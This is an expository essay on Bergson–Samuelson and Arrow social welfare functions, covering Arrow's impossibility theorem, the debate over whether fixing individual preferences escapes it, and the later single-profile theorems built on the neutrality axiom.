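# Bergson–Samuelson and Arrow social welfare functions, and whether fixing people's preferences escapes Arrow's theorem

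## Two meanings of "social welfare function", 1938–1951

A social welfare function ranks the possible states of a society from better to worse. The term is used in welfare economics, which evaluates policies and distributions, and in social choice theory, which studies how many people's preferences can combine into one collective ranking. It has two meanings. The American economist Abram Bergson introduced the first in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. In their sense, the function is a ranking that expresses some ethical view about a society whose members' preferences are taken as given. Around 1950 Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a rule that turns every possible combination of individual preferences into a social ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions, and he concluded that this was a problem for Bergson's kind of function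 too. Bergson, Samuelson and others denied that the theorem applied to them, and the argument lasted for decades.

### Orderings, profiles and the Pareto principle

The things to rank are social states. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow described a social state as a full account of how much of each commodity each person has and how much they work, where productive resources go, and what the community does collectively, including "the erection of statues to famous men".

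An ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of all the states. Complete means that for any two states, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) counts 13 possible orderings of three states, including those with ties. A profile is a list of orderings, one for each person, so with three states there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible profiles for two people and 2,197 for three.

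Economists often represent an ordering with numbers called utilities. If someone ranks a above b above c, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and −7. These utilities are ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters. They are also non-comparable because nobody can infer anything from one person's number being larger than another's. In 1932 the London economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, and many economists of the period wanted to avoid such comparisons.

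That left the Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. In its weak form, x is socially better than y if everyone prefers x to y. Pareto indifference adds that x and y are socially equal if everyone is indifferent between them. In the strict form, x is socially better than y if at least one person prefers x and nobody prefers y.

None of these settles much. Suppose a government taxes one commodity. Arrow pointed out that, under the usual assumptions, it could abolish the tax and redistribute income so that everyone gains. But many redistributions would do this, some better for one person and some for another, and the Pareto principle gives no reason to choose among them.

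### Bergson's function and Samuelson's

Bergson took up this problem as a graduate student at Harvard and published under his birth name, Burk. *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (Burk, 1938) compared the conditions for maximum welfare put forward by Abba Lerner, Pareto, Enrico Barone and the Cambridge economists. To derive such conditions in general form, Bergson used a function E that gives every social state x a number E(x), with higher numbers for better states. Only the order of these numbers matters, because any change that preserves it, such as doubling them all, leaves the best attainable state unchanged.

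The Cambridge economists Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou had also written welfare as a function, the sum of everyone's satisfactions. Bergson objected that they treated this as a matter of fact, when choosing to define social welfare as a sum is a value judgement. His function E can be a sum, but it can also take other forms that reflect different value judgements.

Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) made the function famous. Samuelson allowed it to express anyone's ethics, writing that "Any possible opinion is admissible" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005, *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*). Late in life, he gave Buddha, Saint Francis and Aristotle as examples of people who could each impose an ethical ordering on the world, and noted that their orderings might contradict one another. The definition does not require the members of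 the society to vote on the ordering or agree with it.

Bergson and Samuelson soon considered only functions that respect individual preferences. Bergson called this requirement the "Fundamental Value Propositions of Individual Preference", and Samuelson called it "individualism". This requirement is the Pareto principle, including its indifference clause.

A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. There are two people and three states. Person 1 ranks the states a, b, c from best to worst, and person 2 ranks them c, a, b. Both prefer a to b, so a must stand above b. They disagree about a against c and about b against c, and there the Pareto principle settles nothing. Of the 13 orderings, five keep a above b:

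| Social ranking | E(a) | E(b) | E(c) | a against c | b against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c above a above b | 2 | 1 | 3 | person 2 prevails | person 2 prevails |
| c tied with a, both above b | 2 | 1 | 2 | tie | person 2 prevails |
| a above c above b | 3 | 1 | 2 | person 1 prevails | person 2 prevails |
| a above b, b tied with c | 2 | 1 | 1 | person 1 prevails | tie |
| a above b above c | 3 | 2 | 1 | person 1 prevails | person 1 prevails |

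Each row is a Bergson–Samuelson function for this profile. The ordering a, b, c is the same as person 1's, and c, a, b is the same as person 2's. The other three are compromises, and an ethical observer may pick any of them.

This freedom is also a practical weakness. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the concept, but they call the original function useless for policy decisions because Bergson and Samuelson never specified its shape beyond the Pareto principle.

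### From E to W, and why the utility numbers do not matter

So far E has needed no utility numbers. They enter as a convenience, by way of Pareto indifference. Choose a utility function for each of the n people, U₁ to Uₙ. Every state x then yields a list of numbers, U₁(x), ..., Uₙ(x). If two states yield the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference E has the same value at both. The list alone therefore determines the value, and there is a function W that takes one to the other:

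E(x) = W(U₁(x), ..., Uₙ(x)).

The converse also holds, since any E of this form gives equal values to states that leave everyone indifferent. If an observer ranks states by their number of statues, but no inhabitant cares about statues, the observer has an E but no W. Under the strict Pareto principle, W also rises with each person's utility. Bergson and Samuelson usually also assumed that each person cares only about their own goods and work, which gives the common textbook version, E(x) = W(U₁(x₁), ..., Uₙ(xₙ)), where xᵢ is person i's part of the state.

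Although this notation suggests otherwise, E does not depend on how large the utility numbers are, provided that W changes whenever they do. In the example, if each person's best state gets 3 points, the middle one 2 and the worst 1, a yields the pair (3, 2), b yields (2, 1) and c yields (1, 3). If W adds the two numbers, the totals are 5 for a, 3 for b and 4 for c, which gives the compromise ordering a, c, b.

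We can relabel person 2's utility for c as 10 instead of 3. Person 2's ordering stays the same, so the new index is as good as the old. But adding the utilities now gives c a total of 11, which ranks it above a even though neither person's preferences have changed. The remedy is a new W that converts person 2's 10 back to 3 before adding, which restores the totals to 5, 3 and 4.

Fleurbaey and Mongin write out the general rule. If an increasing function ψᵢ converts person i's old index into the new one, so that Uᵢ′ = ψᵢ(Uᵢ), then the new W is

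W′(v₁, ..., vₙ) = W(ψ₁⁻¹(v₁), ..., ψₙ⁻¹(vₙ)).

The new W undoes each relabelling before it applies the old W, so E does not change. Samuelson had given the same instruction in words in 1947, when he said to change the form of W "so as to leave all social decisions invariant". The plus sign in the example is therefore only part of the notation for a ranking that somebody has already chosen, and it does not imply anything about whose satisfaction is greater.

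Choosing the ranking still means judging between people, since somebody has to decide that person 1's preference between a and c prevails. Samuelson did not always separate such a judgement from a comparison of utilities. Elsewhere in the *Foundations* he equated having a well-defined W with making "interpersonal comparisons of utility". Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that he and Bergson used two definitions at once, one purely ordinal and one that left the status of the utility numbers open.

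### Arrow's rule and his theorem

Arrow came to the subject in the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation, then a research project of the US Air Force, where the logician Olaf Helmer was trying to apply game theory to international relations. The players in such games are countries, and Helmer wanted to know in what sense a country could have a utility function. Arrow replied that Bergson's social welfare function had answered that question, tried to explain how, and ended up with an impossibility proof. He presented a version to the Econometric Society that December. He published the paper in 1950, thanking Bergson for reading the manuscript, and the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951.

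Arrow used "social welfare function" to mean "a process or rule" that assigns a social ordering to each profile in its domain. He and others later also called it a constitution, which is a less confusing name. Majority voting on each pair of states, an obvious candidate for such a rule, can fail to produce an ordering. For example, if three people rank three states ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

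Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. In the form he gave the theorem in 1963, which is now standard, the conditions are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule yields a social ordering for every logically possible profile.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone in a profile prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives ("independence" for short): if everyone ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, society does too.
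- No dictator: there is no person whose every strict preference is also society's, in all profiles.

With three or more alternatives and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all four.

Arrow's original conditions were slightly different. Instead of the Pareto principle, he required that a state never fall in the social ranking because people come to like it more, and that no social comparison be fixed regardless of what people want. He first derived the Pareto principle from these two requirements and independence. He also required only a sufficiently wide range of profiles. In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau found mistakes in the first version of the theorem, and the 1963 edition of the book corrected them.

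Independence is an inter-profile condition, meaning that it links the social orderings that a rule gives to different profiles. Suppose a constitution gives the social ordering a, c, b when person 1 ranks the options a, b, c and person 2 ranks them c, a, b. By independence, society must then rank a above c in every profile where person 1 prefers a to c and person 2 prefers c to a. It must also rank c above b in every profile where person 1 prefers b to c and person 2 prefers c to b.

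In a second profile, person 1 ranks b, a, c and person 2 ranks c, b, a. Each person ranks a against c, and b against c, as before. By independence, society must again put a above c and c above b, and therefore a above b. But both people now prefer b to a, so the Pareto principle requires society to put b above a. The two compromises that involve a tie also fail on this profile, so only person 1's ordering and person 2's ordering remain.

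Someone writing a Bergson–Samuelson function for the first profile has no reason to consider the second and can still choose any of the five rankings. A constitution must assign a social ordering to each of the 169 profiles. Under independence, if every person ranks a pair of alternatives the same way in two profiles, the social orderings for those profiles must also rank that pair the same way.

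Counting points, as clubs often do in elections, avoids the contradiction by giving up independence. If each person's best, middle and worst states get 3, 2 and 1 points, then a scores 5, c 4 and b 3 in the first profile, and b scores 5, c 4 and a 3 in the second. The social ranking of a and c reverses, though neither person has changed how they rank the two.

Arrow's own proof for two people establishes a full impossibility. Suppose society puts x above y when person 1 prefers x and person 2 prefers y. Let person 1 rank x, y, z and person 2 rank y, z, x. Society puts x above y, and it puts y above z because both people do, so it must put x above z even though person 2 prefers z. By independence, it then puts x above z in every profile where person 1 prefers x to z and person 2 prefers z to x. Four more steps of this kind show that person 1 prevails on every pair, in both directions, and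 is therefore a dictator. Without a dictator, society must be indifferent whenever the two people strictly disagree.

That fails as well, and Arrow's proof ends on a profile with the same pattern as the example in the table. Society ranks a above b because both people do, and it ties b with c because they disagree. It must therefore rank a above c. But the two people also disagree about a and c, so a and c should tie.

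### Arrow's claim about Bergson

Arrow knew that his function was a different object from Bergson's. He described his own as "a method of choosing which social welfare function of the Bergson type" would apply. He also distinguished tastes, which concern a person's own consumption, from values, which cover the whole social state and include the person's ideas of equity. Bergson's function starts from tastes and Arrow's from values. Even so, Arrow thought the formal difference between the two definitions "not too important".

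Arrow supposed that everyone in a society accepts the Pareto principle with respect to tastes and shares one view of fair distribution. Because what counts as a fair distribution of goods depends on what people like, this shared ethic yields different social orderings for different sets of tastes. A rule that assigns a social ordering to each set of tastes has the mathematical form of a constitution, so the theorem applies to it if tastes can vary widely. "We cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function", Arrow wrote, that meets his conditions and gives a true ordering "for every set of individual tastes".

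The conclusion depends on independence holding between different sets of tastes, and Arrow granted that this was "perhaps more doubtful" than his other conditions. He tested it on a case with two goods, bread and wine. A distribution that all consider fair gives the wine-lovers more wine and less bread than the abstainers. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers were still not entitled to more than an equal share of the bread, because tastes for things nobody can have should not affect the division of what is left. He acknowledged that this was a value judgement. Independence excludes the view that the wine-lovers should be compensated, but Samuelson had no reason to exclude it, because he treated any opinion as admissible.

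In the same paper, Arrow describes a society in which the theorem is no obstacle. If there is only one commodity and everyone wants more of it for themselves, each person has only one possible ordering. There is then only one profile, so conditions about what happens when orderings change are irrelevant. Ranking states by total output, and states with equal output by any ranking of distributions, gives a social ordering that matches no individual's. Arrow took this mainly as a warning against drawing welfare conclusions from one-commodity models. His critics soon argued that welfare economics never needs more than one profile.

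## The objection that preferences are given, 1952–1967

### Little's two arguments

The Oxford economist Ian Little was among the first to answer Arrow. In a review with the same title as Arrow's book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Little (1952) argued that the theorem was irrelevant to welfare economics as Bergson and Samuelson understood it. He gave two arguments, one about changing tastes and one about who makes a welfare judgement.

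The argument about tastes begins with the Bergson–Samuelson function, which ranks states for people whose preferences are already known. If those preferences change, an observer will want a new ranking, but Little saw no reason why it should bear any particular relation to the old one. He called this "a new world and a new order". Arrow's independence condition requires such a relation. If people change their minds about b but everyone still ranks a against c as before, society must also rank a against c as before, whereas Little's observer may reverse that ranking.

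This fits the way welfare economists used the function. Suppose a planner divides fixed stocks of bread and wine between two people so as to maximise W(U₁, U₂). Let W₁ and W₂ be the rates at which W rises with each person's utility. Let b₁ and b₂ be the extra utility each person would get from a little more bread, and v₁ and v₂ the extra utility from a little more wine. At the best division, if both people receive some of each good, no small transfer can raise W, so

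W₁b₁ = W₂b₂ and W₁v₁ = W₂v₂.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives b₁/v₁ = b₂/v₂, so both people would give up the same amount of wine for a little more bread. The ethical weights W₁ and W₂ cancel, so the condition holds for every W that rises with both utilities. Mongin, in *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?*, describes Bergson deriving his 1938 conditions this way, by maximising welfare within technical limits. Tastes enter through the b's and v's and stay fixed throughout, so the derivation doesn't require knowing which W the planner would have chosen if people had liked different things.

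Little's other argument would apply even if tastes never changed. He pictured Arrow's rule as a machine. Each citizen writes on a card whether x is better than y and feeds it in, and the machine prints a card with the result. Little held that every value judgement must be somebody's judgement. On his view, if n citizens feed in cards, there are n value judgements, and the printed card is a ruling between them rather than another value judgement.

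Someone who thinks x better than y can accept a vote for y as binding and still think x better. But if the result were a value judgement that every citizen had to share, this person would have to believe both that x is better and that y is. According to Saito in *Arrow's Social Ordering as Moral Obligation*, both Little and Bergson complained that Arrow had not explained why the members of a society would accept the outcome of a decision process as a judgement about welfare.

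The machine argument is a weaker defence of Bergson's function than it appears. One person can hold an ethical view that gives a ranking for any tastes people might have. Such a view is somebody's judgement, as Little required, but it also has the mathematical form of a constitution, as Arrow had already pointed out, so it cannot meet all of his conditions. The argument about tastes does let the person avoid this problem, by rejecting independence.

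### Constitutions, citizens and officials

The shared name was part of the trouble. In *A Note on "Social Welfare Functions" and Cardinal Utility* (1952), Kemp and Asimakopulos pointed out in a footnote that economists already used "social welfare function" for "a related but distinct concept". They proposed calling Arrow's rule a "constitution", since the word's ordinary meaning suited it. Arrow accepted the suggestion in 1963.

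Their own example of a constitution differed in substance from Arrow's. It used utilities that could be compared between people, so two societies with the same individual orderings could receive different social orderings. No group was always decisive, because whether a group prevailed depended on everyone else's preferences.

Bergson himself answered Arrow in *On the Concept of Social Welfare* (1954), arguing that welfare economics advises citizens, including public officials, each according to the ethical values appropriate for that person. He then described a different conception, in which the economist advises an official who has no ethical aims of his own and only wants to carry out other people's values according to some rule of collective decision. Arrow's theorem implies that this official will find no consistent ordering to follow if the rule has to meet Arrow's conditions. A citizen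 who already has an ethical ranking does not need the rule to provide one.

Bergson also doubted that a collective decision has to be transitive if people value it for its consequences. In the earlier example of three voters who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, a government that follows the majorities may cycle through the options, but each voter loses exactly one of the three votes. Saito quotes Bergson's remark that "a minority fearful of majority exploitation" would not mind the inconsistency. Such a minority might prefer a cycle to a consistent ordering under which it always loses.

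This is a fair challenge to Arrow's demand for a social ordering, though of little use to Bergson's theory. A Bergson–Samuelson function is itself an ordering, so anyone who uses one has already accepted transitivity.

### Arrow's reply in 1963

Arrow answered these critics in the second edition of his book. To the argument about tastes, he replied that an economist could write a Bergson function for any set of preferences, not only the ones people have now. Together, these possible functions form a constitution, a rule that assigns a function to each set of preferences. Bergson and Samuelson had never written down such a rule, but their method implied one.

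This only half answers Little. It shows that there is a rule assigning a ranking to each profile of tastes, which Little could accept. But he had denied that the rankings for different profiles must be related, and the existence of a rule does not relate them.

Arrow conceded more on the question of whose judgement it is. He called Little's distinction "well taken" and agreed that his subject was a social decision process rather than any individual's welfare judgement. But he maintained, as Saito quotes him, that such a process was "a proper explication for the intuitive idea of social welfare". Welfare judgements mattered to him only through the social decisions they led to. He also accepted that Bergson's description of the neutral official fitted his own problem, although Bergson had rejected that conception of welfare economics.

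Arrow supported this view with the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that many metaphysical doctrines can be understood as rules of method that people have mistaken for things. Applied to welfare, the idea is that to describe "the social good" is to say how a society should reach decisions from its members' values, not to identify an object that economists have yet to find.

Samuelson never accepted that programme. In 1947 he had started from an ethical belief "without inquiring into its origins". Suzumura (2019), in *Reflections on Arrow's research program of social choice theory*, considers this the crucial difference between the two approaches. Samuelson's ethical ranking comes from outside the theory, while Arrow asks whether some procedure can build such a ranking from the values of the people concerned.

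Arrow had a good reason to press the question, because giving each citizen a separate Bergson function does not determine what citizens with conflicting ethical rankings should do when they must act together. But his theorem concerns the rule for combining those functions, and it does not show that any one of them is inconsistent.

### Samuelson and the 2,197 patterns

Samuelson joined the dispute in *Arrow's Mathematical Politics* (1967), an essay in a volume edited by the philosopher Sidney Hook. He wrote that many readers "can be forgiven" for thinking that Arrow had proved a Bergson function impossible and so dealt a "death blow" to modern economics, but he thought they were wrong. He admired the theorem as a contribution to the "infant discipline of mathematical politics" and proposed to export it from economics to that field. Arrow had shown that no constitution for a democracy is ideal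 by the standards in his conditions. Samuelson thought this result did not affect the ethical ranking of economic states.

Samuelson's main argument was about how many preference profiles each approach has to cover. With three people and three states, a constitution has to provide a social ordering for each of the 2,197 possible profiles. Bergson, according to Samuelson, needs "one and only one" of these patterns. "It could be any one, but it is only one", he added, in a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote.

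Samuelson took Little's argument about tastes a step further. Little had denied that, when tastes change, the new social ranking must resemble the old one. Samuelson thought that other preference profiles need not be considered at all. Arrow's proof relies on moving between profiles, so it cannot be carried out if there is only one.

Sen (1977) replied in *On Weights and Measures* that Samuelson, by writing "any one", had not restricted which single profile could be given. Samuelson was therefore "combining unrestricted domain with the absence of any inter-profile condition".

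To see why, we can list all 2,197 profiles and put beside each the ranking that an ethical observer would choose if those were people's actual preferences. The completed list is a constitution with an unrestricted domain. Samuelson will use only one line of it, but he allows that line to be any of the 2,197, so he cannot object to the list itself. He can, however, reject a requirement that the rankings on different lines agree in some respect, as independence does.

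With two people, three states and no ties, each person has six possible orderings, so there are 36 profiles. Suzumura counts 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, possible rules, because each profile can be assigned any of six social orderings.

The Pareto principle reduces this number by restricting each profile separately. For each ordering of person 1, the six possible orderings of person 2 leave 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 6 social orderings open, which multiply to 216. Person 1 also has six possible orderings, so 216⁶ rules remain, or about 100 trillion. All of them cover every profile. Only two have a dictator, and adding independence eliminates all the others.

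This calculation uses the same 36 profiles throughout. An observer who chooses a separate ranking for each profile, subject only to the Pareto principle, can do so in 100 trillion ways and can easily avoid dictatorship. Avoiding it becomes impossible when independence links the rankings chosen for different profiles.

Using only one profile gives the observer the same freedom, for the same reason. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, point out that independence is then vacuous, because there is no second profile to compare with the first. Samuelson attributed his escape from Arrow's theorem to having only one profile, but he would also have escaped with all 2,197 if no condition had linked the social rankings for different profiles.

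Fleurbaey and Mongin reach the same conclusion. They think Bergson's defenders should have let the function cover any number of profiles and denied that its ranking for one profile constrains its ranking for another. They excuse Little for not putting it this way, because the mathematician Peter Fishburn did not distinguish conditions within a profile from conditions between profiles until 1973. Samuelson kept to his original wording long after 1973.

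### Which conditions between profiles?

Arrow came to describe the disagreement in similar terms. In 1983 he wrote that Samuelson wanted "any society to have a social welfare function", so letting the function depend on a society's preferences was no great departure from Samuelson's own programme. The discussion got its "bite", he wrote, from the further assumption that the orderings for different societies should be consistent in some way. He repeated the point in a 1986 interview with the social choice theorist Jerry Kelly, published in 1987, saying that the social ranking will vary with the profile and that it is reasonable to impose some condition on how it varies.

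This modest statement is hard to dispute. Suppose two people exchange preference orderings. An observer who thinks names are ethically irrelevant will leave the social ranking unchanged, and if it did change, we would expect a reason. Under Little's "new world and a new order," the ranking could change without explanation, which seems too permissive for someone who claims to be applying an ethical principle.

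But accepting some inter-profile condition does not bring back the impossibility. The rule about exchanged preferences is one, and counting points for best, middle and worst states satisfies both it and the Pareto principle without creating a dictator. Arrow's theorem specifically needs independence. In his lecture, Sen treats such conditions as limits on the information a judgement may use. Independence is a severe limit, since it excludes everything about people's preferences except how they rank the two states being compared. Someone can want an ethical view to be systematic and still think other information is relevant.

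Samuelson was well placed to say this but did not. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that he praised independence in the same 1967 essay. If independence holds across all the rankings an observer might have given, the theorem applies to the whole list, and the single ranking in use must follow one person's strict preferences. Limiting attention to the actual profile would not help, since that profile is on the list too.

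Several economists nevertheless took Samuelson's objection literally and, from 1976, tried to prove an impossibility theorem for one fixed profile. They could not use independence with only one profile, so they needed a condition relating different pairs of states within it.

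## Impossibility theorems for one fixed profile, 1976–1979

### Neutrality in place of independence

Independence imposes no restriction when there is only one profile, so the economists who looked for a single-profile proof used neutrality, which Feldman and Serrano call the "natural replacement" for independence. Neutrality requires that if each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, society also ranks the two pairs the same way.

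In symbols, let x Pᵢ y mean that person i prefers x to y, and let x R y mean that society ranks x at least as high as y. Neutrality then requires the following for any states x, y, z and w:

If, for every person i, x Pᵢ y exactly when z Pᵢ w, and y Pᵢ x exactly when w Pᵢ z, then x R y exactly when z R w.

The earlier example shows how strong neutrality is. Person 1 ranks the states a, b, c and person 2 ranks them c, a, b. Person 1 prefers both a and b to c, while person 2 prefers c to both, so neutrality requires the social ranking to order a and c the same way as b and c. The Pareto principle left five social rankings open, and three of them violate this requirement. One is a, c, b, which puts a above c but b below it. In the other two, c is either tied with a and above b, or tied with b and below a. Excluding these three leaves only person 1's ranking and person 2's ranking.

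Arrow did not have to assume neutrality because, as Fleurbaey and Mongin point out, the standard proof in effect derives it when extending one person's success on one pair of states to every other pair. That extension uses more than one profile, so anyone proving the same conclusion from a single profile has to assume neutrality at the start.

### Kemp and Ng, Parks, and Pollak

Two versions of the theorem appeared in 1976. Murray Kemp, who had helped to propose the name "constitution" in 1952, wrote one with Yew-Kwang Ng, and Robert Parks wrote the other independently. Kemp, Ng, Parks and Robert Pollak all cited Samuelson's 1967 essay as their motive. Pollak took up the problem after reading Kemp and Ng's paper and did not at first know of Parks's.

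Kemp and Ng (1976), in *On the Existence of Social Welfare Functions*, concluded that no "reasonable" Bergson–Samuelson function could be based on individual orderings. Any social ordering that met their conditions had to be lexicographical, meaning that one person's strict preferences determine the social ranking, a second person's count only where the first is indifferent, and so on.

They needed to defend neutrality to call the conditions reasonable, but they said very little in its defence. They called it "similar to" Arrow's independence and described it as requiring that society's ordering of two alternatives depend only on how individuals order them. Fleurbaey and Mongin object that this describes independence rather than neutrality. Independence restricts nothing when there is only one profile, so the description omits the part of the axiom that produces the dictator.

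Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, was more careful. He wrote that his purpose was "not to argue in favor or against the axiom" of neutrality but only to show what followed from it. He still concluded that a Bergson function must either compare utilities between people or be dictatorial. He could draw this conclusion because he took neutrality to express what it means to do without such comparisons. If it does, Bergson and Samuelson had already accepted neutrality, so Parks did not need to argue for it.

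Pollak (1979) gave the clearest statement in *Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Theory of Social Choice*. His theorem has a diversity condition, which requires a single profile to contain much disagreement. For every way the members of society could rank three hypothetical states, there must be three actual states that they do rank that way. Given such a profile, any social ordering that satisfies the weak Pareto principle and neutrality has a dictator.

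Fleurbaey and Mongin credit Pollak with extracting this result from Kemp and Ng's paper, which had many loose ends and used topology that the theorem did not need. Pollak also suggested that nearly every result in social choice theory probably has a single-profile counterpart. If he was right, limiting the theory to one profile would eliminate few impossibility theorems, although the single-profile versions may need extra assumptions.

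### The proof for two people

Feldman and Serrano prove the two-person case in a few lines, using the strict Pareto principle, neutrality and a much milder diversity condition. The condition requires only three states x, y and z such that both people prefer x to y but have opposite preferences between x and z and between y and z. Because individual orderings are transitive, one person must rank the states x, y, z and the other z, x, y, as in the a, b, c example.

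The proof first shows that if society sides with a person in one disagreement, that person is a dictator. Suppose person 1 prefers p to q, person 2 prefers q to p, and society ranks p above q. Take any other two states v and w such that person 1 prefers v to w. If person 2 agrees or is indifferent, society ranks v above w by the strict Pareto principle. If person 2 prefers w to v, the two people disagree over v and w just as they do over p and q, so society ranks v above w by neutrality. Society therefore follows person 1's strict preference whatever person 2 prefers.

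It remains to show that society must side with one person on some pair of alternatives the two disagree about. Both people prefer x to y, so society ranks x above y. They disagree about x and z, so if society ranks either above the other, it sides with one of them, and that person is a dictator.

If society ties x with z to avoid favoring either person, then z must rank above y by transitivity, because x ranks above y. The two people disagree about z and y, so this ranking follows the preference of the one who prefers z, which makes that person a dictator. The dictator also prefers z to x, so society must rank z above x, which contradicts the tie.

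The result depends on the diversity of preferences. Suppose person 1 ranks the states a, c, b and person 2 ranks them c, a, b. Society can tie a with c and put both above b. This ordering satisfies the Pareto principle and neutrality, and neither person is a dictator. It works because the two people disagree only about a and c, and society can tie that pair without contradicting anything else.

The definition of "dictator" is also weaker here than in Arrow's theorem, where the social ordering follows the dictator's strict preferences however people's preferences change. In a single profile, a dictator is anyone whose strict preferences all appear in the social ordering, for whatever reason. Feldman and Serrano list some harmless cases. Someone indifferent between all the states is a dictator by definition. If three members of a committee of five have identical preferences and the committee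 votes by majority, all three are dictators.

They answer that their diversity conditions exclude the cases of identical preferences, and that a dictator who is harmless in one profile may be objectionable in another. The second answer relies on other profiles, which a single-profile theorem was supposed to avoid. A better reason to worry is that in a diverse profile the dictator wins every disagreement, including any in which the dictator gains a little and someone else loses a great deal. An ethical observer with no particular person in mind would still be unlikely to want such a ranking.

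### Why larger groups need more diversity

With three or more people, the mild diversity condition no longer leads to an impossibility. Feldman and Serrano show this with three people and four states:

| Place | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | a | c | a | a |
| 2nd | b | a | c | c |
| 3rd | c | b | d | b |
| 4th | d | d | b | d |

Everyone prefers a to b, and people disagree about a against c and b against c, so the profile meets the condition. Yet majority voting gives a transitive ranking: a, c, b, d. Majority voting also satisfies the Pareto principle and neutrality. It has no dictator, because person 1 is outvoted on b against c, person 2 on a against c, and person 3 on b against d.

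Neutrality restricts the social ranking less here than in the two-person case. There, the two people divide over a and c in the same way as over b and c. With three people, persons 1 and 3 prefer a to c, but only person 1 prefers b to c, so society may treat the two pairs differently.

Pollak's condition restores the impossibility by requiring every possible pattern of disagreement to occur somewhere in the fixed profile, which takes many states. Leaving aside ties and the names of the states, Feldman and Serrano count six patterns for two people, 36 for three, and 6ⁿ⁻¹ for n people. Parks indicated that his similar condition needs at least 3ⁿ states, which is 27 for three people and 59,049 for ten. A committee choosing from a short list will have far fewer. The requirement is less of an obstacle in welfare economics, where goods such as bread and wine are divisible and there are infinitely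 many possible allocations.

Much less diversity can be enough. Feldman and Serrano show this with only four states by exchanging a and b in person 3's ranking, which becomes b, c, d, a. Majorities now prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so the majority ranking has become a cycle.

Their general theorem uses a stronger form of neutrality. If everyone who prefers x to y also prefers z to w, and everyone who prefers w to z also prefers y to x, then a society that ranks x above y must also rank z above w.

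Call a group decisive if society adopts every strict preference that all its members share. Under the stronger neutrality, a group that gets its way on one pair, with everyone else opposed, is decisive. The weak Pareto principle makes the whole society a decisive group, so there must be a decisive group that contains no smaller one. Suppose this group has two or more members. The diversity condition then supplies three states on which its members form two camps:

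| First camp | Second camp | Everyone outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| x | z | y |
| y | x | z |
| z | y | x |

The whole group prefers x to y, so society ranks x above y. If society also ranks x above z, the first camp has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive by itself. Otherwise society ranks z at least as high as x, and therefore above y, so the second camp has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive by itself. In both cases a smaller group is decisive, which contradicts the starting assumption. The group must therefore consist of one person, who is a dictator.

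This diversity condition applies only to groups that are already decisive, so it asks for far fewer patterns than Pollak's.

### The chocolates and the jury

In 1999 Little withdrew his 1952 objection because of Kemp and Ng's theorem. The theorem avoids his argument about changing tastes by keeping everyone's tastes fixed, but it relies on neutrality, an assumption Little had no reason to accept. Fleurbaey and Mongin regret the retraction and see no sign in it that he had taken in the clarifications of the intervening years.

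Samuelson had addressed the same theorem in 1977 without retracting anything. In *Reaffirming the Existence of "Reasonable" Bergson–Samuelson Social Welfare Functions*, he accepted that the conclusion followed from the axioms, but thought it followed far too easily because neutrality was "gratuitous" and already close to dictatorship.

His example is a box of 100 chocolates for two people, each of whom would happily eat them all. The division (100, 0) gives all of them to person 1. Many observers would rank (99, 1), which moves one chocolate to person 2, above (100, 0). Person 1 prefers (100, 0) and person 2 prefers (99, 1).

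In the choice between (1, 99) and (0, 100), person 1 again prefers the division that gives person 1 more, and person 2 again prefers the other. Because their preferences are opposed in the same way as before, neutrality requires the observer to side with person 2 again and take away person 1's last chocolate. The same reasoning puts (0, 100) above every other division. An observer who approves giving one chocolate to someone who had none must therefore approve giving that person the whole box. Samuelson wrote, "One need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

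In both comparisons person 1 loses and person 2 gains, and under neutrality the observer may consider nothing else. The observer therefore cannot take into account how many chocolates each person already has, although a judgement about distribution depends on it.

David Mayston had made the same point with a life-or-death example in *The Idea of Social Choice* (1974), a neglected book that Fleurbaey and Mongin bring back to attention. Suppose an observer would take one pound from person 1 to save person 2 from starving. Under neutrality, the observer must also let person 1 starve so that person 2 can have one more pound, because in both cases person 2 favors the choice and person 1 opposes it.

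Pollak doubted neutrality even in politics. Fleurbaey and Mongin report his argument that if a group of jurors can elect Smith over Jones as foreman against the opposition of the rest, neutrality entitles the same group to convict the defendant against the same opposition. Courts that let a jury choose its foreman by majority but require unanimity for a guilty verdict reject this with good reason, since a wrongful conviction does more harm than a poor choice of foreman. Pollak also called neutrality "unacceptable" for a Bergson–Samuelson function, the case in dispute, although his paper was one of the three that established the theorem. Another of the three declined to defend neutrality, the theorem's main axiom.

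Feldman and Serrano consider the chocolate example vivid but not a compelling reason to give up neutrality. They reply that the observer need not have ranked (99, 1) above (100, 0). If society ranks those two divisions equally, neutrality requires it to rank all the divisions equally, and no contradiction follows.

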